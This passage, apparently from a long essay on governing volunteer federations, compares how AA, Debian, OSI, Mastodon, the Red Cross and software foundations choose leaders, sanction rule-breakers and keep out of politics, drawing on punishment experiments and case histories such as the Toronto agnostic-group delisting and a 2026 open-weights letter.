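- Affiliates: 47 / 3 ≈ 15.7, so the quota is 16.
- Individuals: 148 / 2 = 74, so the quota is 75.

Sixteen organisations could thus guarantee someone a place on a board whose decisions affect software licensing all over the world.

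In January 2026 the board of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) cancelled that spring's election. The minutes, *2026-01-16 Board Meeting* (2026), give several reasons: two of the three employees who used to run the elections had left, a new executive director was about to start, and the votes had not made the board more representative. One director, Josh Berkus, voted against cancelling. The public announcement, *2026 OSI Elections Update* (2026), was blunter and called the elections "performatively democratic while being gameable".

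That criticism was partly fair, but cancelling the vote left the choice of directors to a board of eleven people. The board also set up a working group to design a new system, and all six of its initial members were sitting directors, according to the Open Source Initiative's *2026-02-20 Board Meeting* (2026). They included Anne-Marie Scott, one of two directors whose terms the board extended to October because there would be no election. OSI later asked for the public's views in its *OSI Governance Survey* (2026), but kept individual answers confidential to the working group unless respondents asked to share them.

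Observers disagreed about how much had gone wrong. A member of OSI's forum saw only minor faults in the 2025 vote and thought the word "election" had misled people. In the comments on LWN's *OSI pauses 2026 board election cycle* (2026), one reader pointed out that Debian had held binding elections for most of OSI's existence. Another answered that a Debian leader is quite different from the board of an American charity. A third mentioned Software in the Public Interest, a charity that holds money for Debian and elects its board, but rarely has more candidates than seats.

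The Open Source Initiative's *Evolving How OSI Is Supervised*, published on 2 December 2026, announces the next stage and promises transparent governance that suits both OSI's bylaws and the wider open-source world. New procedures will make the directors more answerable only if someone outside the board can reject or remove a director.

### Evidence for the safeguards

Organised competition for office has the best evidence behind it. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described an American printers' union in which two permanent parties contested elections and incumbents often lost. Each party had experienced candidates and its own way of reaching members, both of which Michels expected an opposition to lack. The union also had unusual advantages. Printers spent much of their free time together, and their officials earned little more than they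 did, so officials could lose office without great hardship.

This fits badly with AA's approach, because the Third Legacy procedure is meant to discourage parties. AA may need parties less, since its delegates leave after two years and its office can't give orders to the groups.

There is reasonable evidence that rotation removes incumbents, but it may shift their influence to people who stay. For *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (2006), John Carey, Richard Niemi and colleagues surveyed legislators in all fifty American states and found that term limits weakened party leaders and committee chairs and strengthened governors and civil servants. Legislators who faced a limit also paid less attention to their districts. AA's delegates are amateurs who meet once a year, so the office and the trustees could gain even more from their inexperience.

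Drawing lots has some experimental support. In a laboratory study, *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (2020), Joël Berger, Margit Osterloh and colleagues found that overconfident leaders took less advantage of their position when they were chosen partly by lot than when they were chosen purely by competition. The experiment was a short game among strangers, however, so the result may not hold for delegates who serve for two years.

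The main evidence for lazy consensus, the technical veto and AA's right of appeal is that Apache and AA have long used them and still function. That is weak evidence that these rules restrain leaders. AA's practice of drawing a name from a hat could provide a better test of its rules. When an area election is settled this way, chance decides between the candidate most voters preferred and the runner-up. If areas kept records of these elections, researchers could check whether the majority's favourites made better delegates.

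## Dealing with people and groups that break the rules

The leaders of these federations can punish very few people, so ordinary members usually have to deal with rule-breakers themselves. Suppose a man at an AA meeting has been talking for twenty minutes. Anyone could interrupt him, and the whole room would benefit. But whoever does it risks an argument and will probably see him again next week, so each listener would rather someone else did it.

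In the problem Olson described, people leave the work of producing a shared benefit to others. Penalties for those who don't help might solve it, but punishing people is also unpleasant work that benefits everyone, so members may leave that to others too. Social scientists call this the second-order problem.

### Experiments on punishment

The economists Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether people would punish at their own expense. They put 112 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens a round. A student could keep the tokens or put some into a common project, and each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. The possible earnings show why people are tempted to free-ride:

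- If all four contribute everything, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens.
- If nobody contributes, each keeps 20.
- If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free rider earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, and the others earn 24 each.

In half of the rounds, students could then see what each member had contributed and pay to fine one another. Each penalty point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. Punishers paid more per point for larger fines, with two points costing two tokens and ten points costing thirty.

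If one contributor gives the free rider two points, the free rider drops from 44 tokens to 35.2, which is still more than the 32 he would have earned by contributing. If two contributors each give him two points, he drops to 26.4 and would have earned more by contributing. The third contributor can then avoid the cost of punishing and keep 24 tokens, while the two who punished have 22 each.

If all the students had cared only about money, nobody would have paid for a fine, and the threat of fines would have changed nothing. In fact, it made a large difference:

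| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Contributions jumped as soon as groups that had played without fines were allowed to use them, before anyone could pay to impose one. In groups whose members stayed the same, students who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the rest received 6.8 penalty points on average, which cost them about two-thirds of their earnings.

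Fehr and Gächter ran a similar game with 240 students in 2002 and made sure that no two of them met more than once, so punishers couldn't benefit later from a free rider's better behaviour. Even so, 84% of the students punished somebody at least once, and they reported a good deal of anger at free riders. Anger may partly solve the second-order problem, since angry people may punish without working out whether they will benefit.

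Fines also destroy money. Gächter and two colleagues found in 2008 that groups able to use fines were poorer after ten rounds than groups without them, but richer after fifty, because by then their members contributed a lot and rarely had to fine anyone.

People seem to use penalties better if they can talk first. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner had groups of eight students share a resource that lost value when overused. In the version with the strongest temptation to overuse it, students who could neither talk nor punish earned about 21% of the most they could have made from the resource. Fines without discussion raised this to 37%, but only 9% was left after the cost of the fines. Groups that held one discussion and chose their own system of fines earned 93%, or 90% after costs. These groups had chosen to have fines, so they may have been more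 cooperative to begin with.

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 people choose between two groups in an experiment published in 2006. Members of one group could pay to fine or reward each other, and members of the other couldn't. Only about 37% chose the group with fines at first. By the last of 30 rounds, 93% had moved there, and they were contributing nearly everything they had to a shared fund. The few people left in the other group contributed almost nothing. People may therefore dislike penalties in advance but prefer a group that has them once they have seen both.

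Penalties can also hit the wrong people. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter reported results from the same game, played by 1,120 people in 16 cities. In some cities people often fined members who had contributed at least as much as they had. This was rare in Boston, where contributions with fines averaged 18 tokens out of 20, and common in Athens, where they averaged less than 6. Some of these fines were probably revenge by people who had been fined earlier. Such fines were more common in countries with weak civic norms and a weak rule of law, although 16 cities are too few to establish the cause.

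These games show that many people will punish a stranger at their own expense, and that the threat alone changes behaviour. But they leave out much of what makes punishment hard in a movement. The computer reports every contribution exactly, the target doesn't learn who fined him, and nobody can leave. In an AA group, members may disagree about whether a man did anything wrong. He will probably find out who complained, and he can go to another meeting. In a 2008 study, the economist Nikos Nikiforakis let players retaliate against those who had fined them. People punished less, and cooperation fell.

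### How AA members handle one another

*Communal Individualism* (Hoffmann 2002) describes what AA members do when someone misbehaves. Hoffmann, a sociologist, attended 107 meetings of 22 groups in a city in the American South between June 2000 and May 2001. He took no notes during the meetings and dictated what he remembered as he drove away, so his quotations are approximate. He had also attended about 150 meetings a few years earlier to find out whether he had a drinking problem, and decided that he didn't.

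Members mostly dealt with small offences by showing that they were bored. When someone talked for too long, they looked at their watches, scraped their chairs or went for coffee. During one long speech, three people got up at the same time. These signals take almost no effort and are easy to deny, which makes the second-order problem of getting members to enforce the rules much smaller. A member who did speak up often pretended to be talking about himself, saying for example that he too had talked too much when he was new.

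Members also used conversation to bring people back into line. If a woman complained angrily about her treatment centre, the chair might describe her trouble as the difficulty all alcoholics have with change and suggest what had helped him. Hoffmann calls this "integrative therapy", because it corrects members by stressing what they have in common with the others.

More serious quarrels usually ended with somebody leaving. One member told Hoffmann about a Friday meeting that drew 100 to 120 people. After the group agreed to let members talk about gambling and sex, most of the regulars stopped coming and attendance fell to fifteen. In a city with more than 1,130 meetings a week, people who dislike one group can easily find another, but a member in a small town with one weekly meeting has to put up with the offender or stop going.

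Status affected who could correct whom. Veterans criticised newcomers openly, while newcomers generally tolerated what veterans did or complained about it behind their backs. Rules therefore restrained respected members much less than new ones.

Members rarely called the police. In one case, they called because a large man who had stopped taking his psychiatric medication was pacing the room and shouting, and nobody could calm him. After an earlier removal, the group had voted not to let him disrupt meetings, but was willing to have him back if he behaved. Hoffmann also retells a case from an earlier study of AA, in which the owner of a clubhouse where groups met called the police to deal with members who questioned how he ran it. People with the power to remove others can use it against their critics as well as against people who cause harm.

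The Alcoholics Anonymous essay on the ninth Tradition relies on relapse as the penalty for members who break the rules. This would avoid the second-order problem of getting people to punish rule-breakers, because nobody has to inflict the penalty. But a member can bully newcomers for twenty years and stay sober, and the newcomer he drives away may be the one who relapses.

Hoffmann's evidence suggests that AA members often discipline each other informally, which AA's account leaves out. But the evidence comes from one observer in one city, who mostly met people who had stayed. Anyone who left AA because of another member's behaviour would have been missing from the meetings he attended.

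### Toronto delists its agnostic groups

AA's local offices, called intergroups, can impose a stronger penalty. The groups in a city set up an intergroup to list meetings, answer the telephone and distribute literature. If it removes a group from its list, the group can keep meeting, but newcomers who call the office won't hear about it.

In Toronto, two groups for atheists and agnostics, Beyond Belief and We Agnostics, used versions of the Twelve Steps without God. On 31 May 2011, the Greater Toronto Area Intergroup voted 24 to 15, with 9 abstentions, to remove both groups from its membership and its meeting lists. AA Agnostica's *Agnostics and Human Rights* tells this history from the groups' side, but it gives dates and vote counts and quotes official documents.

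AA's New York office contributed to the decision by mistake. In April a staff member had written that the office didn't list groups it knew had changed the Steps. She corrected herself on 14 June, two weeks after the vote, and explained that groups were listed at their own request and that no member or group had the right to judge another. The Intergroup's newsletter printed her correction in September.

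In March 2012 the Intergroup voted 59 to 19 against restoring the two groups, and in April it voted 27 to 17 to suspend a third, Widening Our Gateway. It then held a referendum on a rule that a group must adopt the Steps, Traditions and Concepts to be recognised. Members approved the rule by 832 to 286, but only 72 of the area's 330 groups took part.

Lawrence Knight, a founder of We Agnostics, spent more than two years writing letters and talking to officials. In September 2014 he complained to the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario, which hears discrimination cases. Ontario law forbids discrimination in services because of creed, and the province's human rights commission holds that this protects people who have no religion.

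The Intergroup's defence was awkward for the rest of AA. According to the tribunal's decision of 17 February 2016, reproduced in Roger C.'s *AA Atheists and Human Rights*, the Intergroup argued that its purpose included practising a belief in God and that members of its groups therefore had to believe in God. It claimed an exemption that lets religious and some other organisations restrict membership to the people they mainly serve. It also said Knight's group was free to form its own intergroup. The tribunal ruled only that Knight's case had enough of a chance to go ahead, without deciding who was right.

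AA has always told the public that it isn't a religious organisation. In October 2016 the board of A.A. World Services, AA's publishing company, voted unanimously to remove the Toronto Intergroup from the company's directory because of what the Intergroup had told the tribunal. The Intergroup had earlier imposed the same penalty on the agnostic groups.

The two sides began mediation 18 days later and reached a settlement in January 2017. An unsigned copy of the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario's *Minutes of Settlement* (2017) sets out the terms:

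- The Intergroup could recognise any group "acknowledging or adopting" the Steps and Traditions, whatever its members believed.
- Knight's group could return to the list immediately.
- The Intergroup admitted that its response to Knight's first complaints had not been as constructive as it could have been, and agreed to pay him $5,000.
- It didn't admit liability, and Knight didn't withdraw his allegations.

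The word "acknowledging" made agreement possible because Beyond Belief had always told its meetings that its Steps were adapted from the original ones, and so had already acknowledged the official text without adopting it. Knight called the result "huge" in *Toronto Alcoholics Anonymous Intergroup re-affirms right to inclusion, regardless of beliefs* (CNW, 2017), a press release from the legal centre that represented him.

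AA Agnostica gives much of the credit to pressure from New York. The timing fits, but the Intergroup also faced a full hearing it might have lost, so either threat could have been enough. Delisting seems to have done little to stop agnostic meetings. Greater Toronto had 14 of them after the settlement, according to *Beyond Belief Agnostics and Freethinkers*, Joe C's history of one of the delisted groups, which the Intergroup printed in its newsletter.

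In 1946 the New York office had refused to use its directory against either side in Detroit. The Toronto representatives showed no such restraint, and voting to delist the agnostic groups demanded almost nothing of each of them. Penalties that are easy to impose solve the second-order problem of getting members to punish rule-breakers, but they also make it easy to punish people who are merely different. The agnostic groups were helping alcoholics stop drinking, which is what AA exists to do.

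### Expulsion from Debian and blocking on Mastodon

Debian's account managers, the volunteers who approve new developers, can also suspend or expel existing ones. A suspended or expelled developer can no longer upload or vote. Because named people have this unpleasant job, other developers don't have to wait for somebody to volunteer.

The managers can also choose a milder penalty, in line with Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions. In December 2018 they withdrew the full membership of a long-standing developer after complaints about his conduct, but let him keep uploading his packages as a Debian Maintainer. Other developers argued about the case for weeks, and some objected that the managers had investigated, judged and punished him in private. Handling cases privately protects people who complain, but it also stops everyone else from checking whether the decision was fair.

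The managers soon published an appeal procedure. A developer has 30 days to appeal, and the penalty stays in force in the meantime. Debian's New Members Committee, mostly people who handle applications, then votes in secret, and a simple majority can overturn the decision. Toronto's agnostic groups had no comparable body to appeal to within AA, which is partly why Knight went to a government tribunal.

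Expulsion can't stop a former member from continuing the dispute elsewhere. One former Debian developer published attacks on the project from websites with "Debian" in their addresses. In 2022 Debian persuaded an arbitration panel to transfer one of the addresses, debian.community, but couldn't stop him from publishing under another name.

Mastodon is a social network of thousands of independently run servers whose users can follow and write to one another. Nobody can expel a server from the network, because anyone may run the software. But each server's administrator can "limit" another server, which hides its posts from people who don't follow their authors, or suspend it, which cuts off all contact between the two servers.

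In July 2019 Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, moved to Mastodon's software and became one of the largest servers running it. Many administrators of other servers blocked Gab, and several developers of Mastodon apps stopped their apps from connecting to it. Gab kept its own users but could reach few people on other servers, and it later disconnected from the network. Blocking Gab immediately protected an administrator's own users, so each administrator had a selfish reason to do it, and the second-order problem hardly arises in such cases.

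A block affects everybody on the blocked server. In late 2022 many administrators blocked journa.host, a server for journalists, after a row that involved only a few of its members. Uninvolved members also lost readers on the servers that blocked it. Such blocks give users a reason to press their own administrator to act against troublemakers, but they are a crude form of collective punishment. Administrators also share lists of servers to block, so one person's hasty judgement can spread to servers whose administrators never looked at the evidence.

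The Mastodon project, which develops the software, has some influence through its server directory. Since 2019 it has listed only servers that promise to moderate actively against racism, sexism, homophobia and transphobia. A server that breaks the promise loses its listing but can stay online, much as a delisted AA group can keep meeting.

### Sexual predation on newcomers in AA

AA members call sexual advances to newcomers "thirteenth stepping", a grim joke. Hoffmann lists it among the things members are supposed to avoid. A fifteen-year member told him about a man with more than fourteen years in AA who took up with a woman who had been there for two months. The man "took control over her program", and the two later married, unhappily by this account. The member who told the story disapproved, but his response was to stay away from the man's meetings and gossip about him.

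Nobody knows how common such behaviour is, because AA keeps no records of it. In a survey of 55 women in AA, published by Cathy Bogart and Carol Pearce in 2003, 35% said that a member had made a pass at them and 29% said they had felt seduced. The sample was small and not random, and the figures include behaviour that falls well short of assault.

The methods that work on a long-winded speaker don't suit this problem well. The advance usually happens in private, and the newcomer may not know that other members would disapprove. She may also depend on the man. Newcomers normally choose a sponsor, an experienced member who guides them through the Steps, and Hoffmann often heard members say that staying sober meant doing what your sponsor told you. Partly for this reason, AA advises newcomers to choose a sponsor of the same sex, but nobody has to follow the advice, and it doesn't protect gay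 members in the same way.

If the victim complains, she is a new member accusing a respected one. Many people in her position leave to avoid him, and he stays in the group. If a group does expel him, he can go to a meeting across town, where people may know him only by his first name.

In 2007 *Newsweek* and the *Washington Post* reported on Midtown, a large AA group in the Washington area. Former members said that older men had pressed young women and teenage girls into sex, and that sponsors had told people to drop outside friends and stop taking psychiatric medication. Other members said the group had saved their lives. AA's New York office replied that it had no authority over individual groups, but some churches stopped letting Midtown use their rooms.

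Group autonomy left nobody responsible. The members best placed to stop the abuse belonged to the group where it was happening, and some of the accused were among its leaders. Other groups could say it was none of their business. The fourth Tradition makes an exception for matters that affect other groups or AA as a whole. A group that harmed teenagers would surely qualify, but the Tradition doesn't specify who should decide or what they should do.

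The journalist Gabrielle Glaser reported a worse case for ProPublica in 2014. A man Karla Brada Mendez had met through AA killed her in 2011. He had a history of violence, and courts had ordered him to attend meetings. Glaser also reported that AA's trustees had considered the problem of predatory members in 2009 and left it to the groups. AA couldn't have vetted him without giving up open membership, but somebody could have warned newcomers that other members might be dangerous and that courts had sent some of them.

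AA's New York office has since published safety guidance, including a card that groups can read aloud. The card asks people not to do anything that might endanger others. It says that calling the authorities doesn't violate the Traditions, and recommends doing so when someone may have broken the law. Related guidance says that anonymity doesn't protect criminal behaviour, and suggests that groups discuss in advance how to handle a disruptive or threatening person.

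AA's official guidance probably helps a little. A member who wants to object can now point to it, and nobody can credibly claim that AA forbids calling the police. But the guidance is voluntary, and a group run by the offender's friends can ignore it. Much of the behaviour is also legal, such as a sponsor pursuing an unhappy woman two weeks after her last drink.

An intergroup that can delist a group over the wording of the Steps could also delist one that repeatedly shelters a predator, and so at least stop sending newcomers there. It could also name two people to receive complaints, as a company or a church might. The main objection is that these people would have to judge disputed accusations without the power to make anyone testify, and might use their position against members they disliked. What happened in Toronto shows that this danger is real. It would be smaller if they heard only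 complaints about harm to a person and their decisions could be appealed to people from another city.

### Which breaches peer pressure can handle

Peer pressure works well when everyone can see the breach, members can object without much trouble, and the person who broke the rule wants to stay welcome. Many everyday breaches in a federation meet these conditions, such as long speeches, rudeness and missed chores. Peer pressure would probably also work on a treasurer who wants to accept a gift from a brewery, if he has to mention it at a business meeting.

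Social disapproval works badly against conduct that happens in private, particularly when the offender has high standing and the victim has little. It is also weak against people who don't need the group's approval because an employer or a large following elsewhere supports them. These cases need somebody outside the offender's circle who has the job of hearing complaints and the power to withdraw something the offender values, such as an account, a listing or the use of a room.

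## Staying out of politics

People who agree on a movement's purpose may disagree about nearly everything else. An AA meeting can include a socialist, a police officer and a woman who owns a bar, and AA would lose some of them if it adopted the politics of the others. Federations use three rules to keep such disagreements from splitting them. People often call all three "neutrality", but they forbid different things.

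| Rule | A breach | What the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion on outside issues | AA calls for a higher tax on spirits | Members campaign for the tax under their own names |
| No endorsement or alliance | An AA group lets a clinic put AA's name in its brochure | The group holds meetings at the clinic |
| No side in a conflict | A Red Cross society supports its country's invasion of a neighbour | The society treats the wounded of both armies and asks both to spare civilians |

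A movement can keep one of these rules and break another. The Red Cross's principle of neutrality requires it to avoid taking sides in wars and to stay out of "controversies of a political, racial, religious or ideological nature". In the 1990s the International Committee of the Red Cross campaigned for a worldwide ban on landmines, which several governments opposed. The campaign didn't favour either side in any war, but it did take a position on a disputed law. The committee saw the ban as part of its work of protecting civilians.

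The law requires some neutrality. American charities such as the Apache Software Foundation can lobby a little for or against a bill, but they lose their tax exemption if they support a candidate for office.

### AA's silence on outside issues

Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) stays silent on outside issues under its tenth Tradition. AA's *Tradition Ten* (2021), an essay first published in 1953, explains that the movement's survival matters far more than any support it could give another cause. Members remain free to act on public issues as individuals.

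The long form of the Tradition singles out politics, sectarian religion and "alcohol reform". It includes alcohol reform even though AA members know more than most people about what drinking does. A member can support or oppose a liquor tax and still help another alcoholic stop drinking. AA Grapevine's *Practice These Principles* (1994), a checklist for members, gives a much broader list of outside issues, including vitamins, tranquillisers, jails, legal marijuana and even Al-Anon. Members may describe their own experience of any of these, as long as nobody mistakes it for AA's opinion.

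The rule's effect is hard to tell. The 1953 essay quotes an old-timer who had hardly ever heard members argue heatedly about religion, politics or reform, so the Tradition may have recorded a habit more than it created one. Members did quarrel constantly about AA's own affairs. A company director who had just voted to spend $100,000 at work might lose his temper at an AA meeting over $25 worth of stamps. AA regards these quarrels as harmless because they were nearly always about how to help more alcoholics.

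### A charity appeal with the founders' names on it

The sixth Tradition, which keeps AA's name off other people's projects, owes a good deal to an embarrassment in 1946. In 1944 Marty Mann, one of the first women to get sober in AA, had set up the National Committee for Education on Alcoholism. Like most AA members, she wanted the public to see alcoholism as a disease and hospitals to admit alcoholics. Bill W. at first let her say publicly that she belonged to AA, and the committee printed his name and Bob Smith's on its letterhead.

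In 1946 the committee used that letterhead to ask the public for money. Anyone who recognised the names could reasonably have thought the money was for AA. White and Kurtz write that local members protested strongly, and that AA's leaders then decided that only "total non-affiliation" would work. A 1947 statement barred AA groups from endorsing, financing or allying with any other cause, "however good". Members could still work for constructive, uncontroversial projects as individuals, if they were careful with AA's name.

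The separation also left Mann's charity free to lobby. In 1969 she and Bill W. both testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Harold Hughes, a recovering alcoholic, and the next year Congress passed a law to fund treatment. AA could stay silent partly because another organisation was arguing for treatment. Bill W.'s testimony also shows how hard it can be to separate a member's views from AA's, since few senators would have thought of its co-founder as just another citizen.

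### Why the Washingtonians collapsed

AA's favourite evidence for staying out of politics is the fate of the Washingtonians. According to the essay on the tenth Tradition, they almost found the answer to alcoholism but let politicians and reformers use them. Their speakers took sides over slavery and then set out to reform the whole country's drinking, and within a few years the movement could no longer help alcoholics.

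Historians partly agree. Six drinkers founded the Washingtonian movement in Baltimore in April 1840, and temperance campaigners soon paid for its speakers to travel. In *The Washingtonian Movement*, Maxwell (1950) attributes the decline mainly to this mixing with the wider temperance movement, much as Arthur S. does. At the Baltimore society's first anniversary parade, about 1,000 reformed drunkards marched with 5,000 other members and friends. Temperance leaders valued the drunkards' stories mainly as a way to revive their own campaign, and lost interest in them when audiences did.

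But Maxwell's account also contains two facts that don't fit AA's version well. First, the Washingtonians already had a rule against politics. An 1842 handbook advised new societies to ban party politics and sectarian religion in their constitutions. Second, part of their trouble came from refusing to support legal prohibition. Most Washingtonians believed in "moral suasion", winning over drinkers and liquor sellers by kindness. When temperance leaders turned to prohibition, they began to see the Washingtonians as an obstacle.

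Maxwell also discusses several other explanations for the decline:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Problem with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility to religion | Some speakers abused ministers, and some churches shut their doors | Only a few extremists were hostile, and most Protestant conventions endorsed the movement |
| Weak organisation | The local societies had no links to one another | Boston's society was well organised and was still meeting in 1860, but many others were not |
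| Competition | The Sons of Temperance paid members $4 a week in sickness and had 232,233 members by 1850 | Washingtonians founded it because many members were already breaking their pledge |
| Boredom | Audiences tired of hearing drunkards' stories | AA members have told similar stories for about ninety years, though mostly to one another |

Local records show the order of events more clearly. *The Significance of the Alcohol Prohibitionists for the Washington Temperance Societies* (Blumberg, 1980) follows the society in Paterson, New Jersey, through the town's newspaper. Thirty people founded it in May 1841. By the summer of 1842, prohibitionists held many of its leading posts, and its secretary was warning members to avoid "all political manoeuvring". The society dropped him that October for drinking. In November 1844, its leaders asked members to circulate a petition for a ban on Sunday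 liquor sales.

In March 1846 the society declared itself neutral on political and religious questions. A week later a committee member named Tuttle resigned in disgust, complaining that members could hold a temperance meeting in the hall, then walk into the next room and hold a political one. That August members argued over whether to vote only for candidates who supported a licensing law. By late 1847 the town's churches were holding temperance meetings without the society.

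Blumberg considers the prohibitionists a major cause of the decline. However, by 1842, two years before the petition, the Paterson society was already in debt, its boys' branch had closed, and the meetings where members told their stories had stopped. Blumberg's account of one town can't show whether the prohibitionists drove the drinkers away or took over a society that the drinkers were leaving anyway.

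The Washingtonians are therefore weak evidence that political silence keeps a movement alive, but better evidence about how to word the rule. Their ban on party politics did not clearly cover liquor laws, which many members considered the society's own business. AA lists alcohol reform as an outside issue. It also admits only people who want to stop drinking, so prohibitionists cannot easily join and take over its offices.

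### The Belarus Red Cross and the Linux maintainers

In July 2023 Dzmitry Shautsou, the head of the Belarus Red Cross, told state television that his society was helping to bring children to Belarus from Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. He had also visited occupied territory. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, which coordinates the national societies, investigated and told the Belarus society to dismiss him by 30 November. The society refused, and the federation suspended it.

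The suspension took away the society's membership rights and stopped new international funding. It couldn't remove Shautsou, who kept his job, or stop the society from working inside Belarus with the government's support. The penalty may also have hurt Belarusians who relied on the society and had no say in its leadership. But doing nothing could have endangered Red Cross workers elsewhere, because an army that thinks the Red Cross helps its enemy has less reason to let its ambulances through.

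The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, lost its neutrality in a different way. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of its senior developers, removed about a dozen people, most with Russian email addresses, from the file that lists its maintainers. He gave only "various compliance requirements" as the reason. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse the change and told critics that, as a Finn, he would not support Russian aggression.

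Another maintainer, James Bottomley, later explained more fully that the Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel, is American and has to follow American sanctions. People whose employer was on the sanctions list, or was owned by a company on it, could not stay in the file. Nobody had accused the deleted maintainers of bad work or of breaking the project's rules.

A federation can't be neutral about the laws of the country where its foundation is registered, but it can decide how to explain its compliance. Torvalds made a legal duty sound like a political choice. A federation can also move its foundation to another country. The organisation behind RISC-V, an open design for computer chips, registered in Switzerland in 2020 because some members worried about American trade restrictions. But Switzerland has sanctions too, so moving only changes which government's rules apply.

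### NixOS and Python turn down money

Contributors to NixOS, a free operating system built by volunteers, quarrelled over a sponsor. In 2023 the organisers of its conference accepted money from Anduril, an American company that makes military drones and surveillance systems, then gave it up after contributors protested. In 2024 the organisers of a North American conference accepted Anduril as a sponsor again.

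Some contributors thought taking the sponsorship money tied their work to weapons, while others thought refusing a lawful company was itself a political statement. The sponsorship was only one of several causes of the crisis. In April 2024 critics published an open letter that also complained about moderation and the influence of Eelco Dolstra, the project's founder. Dolstra agreed to leave the foundation's board, and contributors later elected a steering committee.

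AA never has to judge a donor because it refuses all outside money. A software project that needs sponsors can't copy that, but it can publish its criteria for accepting them before a controversial company applies. It might accept any lawful business, or exclude arms makers. Some people would dislike either policy, but the organisers of a single conference wouldn't have to settle the matter a few weeks before the event.

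The Python Software Foundation faced a clearer choice. In January 2025 it applied for a US government grant of $1.5 million over two years to improve the security of PyPI, the site where programmers download Python packages. The government approved the project but wanted the foundation to promise not to run any programmes that "advance or promote DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) in violation of federal anti-discrimination law. The promise would have covered all of the foundation's work, not only the security project, and the government could have demanded back money the foundation had already spent.

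The grant would have helped the foundation a lot, since its yearly budget was about $5 million. Its mission statement commits it to supporting a "diverse and international community" of programmers, and its board voted unanimously to withdraw. The foundation was deciding how to run its own programmes, and accepting the condition would have been just as political, though many Americans saw the withdrawal as taking a side in a national argument. Supporters gave well over $100,000 in the following days, a small fraction of what the foundation had turned down.

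### Whether silence favours the powerful

Critics of neutrality argue that silence helps whoever is already winning. Archbishop Desmond Tutu, who opposed apartheid in South Africa, said that a mouse with an elephant standing on its tail would not appreciate an onlooker's neutrality.

In October 1942, the International Committee of the Red Cross discussed a public appeal about the treatment of civilians. It already had reports that Germany was murdering Jews, but it decided against the appeal, partly because it feared losing access to prisoners of war. The Committee has since acknowledged that it failed. Some French doctors who had worked in Nigeria during its civil war were dissatisfied with the Committee's reticence there, which led them to help found Médecins Sans Frontières in 1971. Médecins Sans Frontières treats people on all sides but speaks publicly about what its staff see.

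The usual defence of neutrality is that members agree on little outside the purpose. Suppose a movement takes positions on k issues, and a share p of its members agrees with each one. If their views on different issues are unrelated, the share who agree with everything is p multiplied by itself k times:

- With one position and 80% support, 80% of members agree.
- With three, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51% agree with all of them.
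- With five, about 33% do.

Real opinions tend to cluster, so more people would agree with the whole list than this suggests. But opinions often cluster by political party, in which case the movement would gradually become aligned with one party.

There is some experimental evidence that taking sides reduces trust. In a study published in 2023, Floyd Jiuyun Zhang showed some Americans the scientific journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who saw it trusted the journal less, even on science, and were less willing to read its advice on Covid-19. The endorsement barely changed anyone's view of the candidates. The study tested a single reading of one journal's endorsement, so it is only indirect evidence about federations.

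The critics' case against silence is strongest when the wrong falls within the movement's purpose. The Red Cross exists to protect civilians in wartime, so mass murder was always its concern, although it had a real reason to fear the consequences of speaking out. AA has much less reason to comment on a war.

A movement that stays neutral on public questions must still treat its own members fairly. White and Kurtz describe how a gay man asked to join the Akron group in 1937, when most Americans would have regarded him as a disgrace to it. After members had argued for some time, Bob Smith asked whether Jesus would turn the man away. They decided that an alcoholic who wanted help could join, and they didn't need a view on the laws against homosexuality to do so.

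### When a law threatens the mission

A movement may also face a law that would prevent its work. In January 2012 the US Congress was considering two bills against online piracy, and many Wikipedia editors feared that the bills would make the site responsible for every link its users posted. More than 1,800 editors discussed how to respond. On 18 January the English edition hid its articles for a day and asked American readers to contact their representatives. Congress shelved the bills that week, though many other websites had protested too.

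Some editors thought a neutral encyclopaedia should never campaign. Sue Gardner, who then ran the Wikimedia Foundation, answered that Wikipedia's articles are neutral but its existence is not. Seven years later the German edition shut down for a day to protest a European copyright law, but the European Parliament passed it.

In a formal vote in December 2023, Debian's developers approved a public statement on proposed European rules for software security, which many of them feared would make volunteers liable for flaws in code they gave away. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons and What's Next* (2026) links to a standing programme, the Open Policy Alliance, which gives non-profits a voice in such debates. Software movements are much more willing than AA to comment on laws, partly because legislators often regulate software but have never tried to prevent AA meetings.

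### The open-weights letter of July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a free open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones. The Trump administration was reportedly thinking of banning Chinese models of this kind (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). On 24 July a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter to American policymakers.

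In their letter, which doesn't mention China, the signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models cheaply and free customers from depending on one supplier. They admit that developers lose control of the weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they think openness may make AI safer, because more people can find flaws and defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. They ask for more computing power for researchers, shared datasets, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation (training one model on another's outputs), though they accept legal action against unlawful copying.

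James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing from the first list of signatories. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, including OpenAI, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, and Google joined later. Most of the signatories are businesses with an interest in the outcome. As Forlini points out, Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, and companies such as Replit build products on them.

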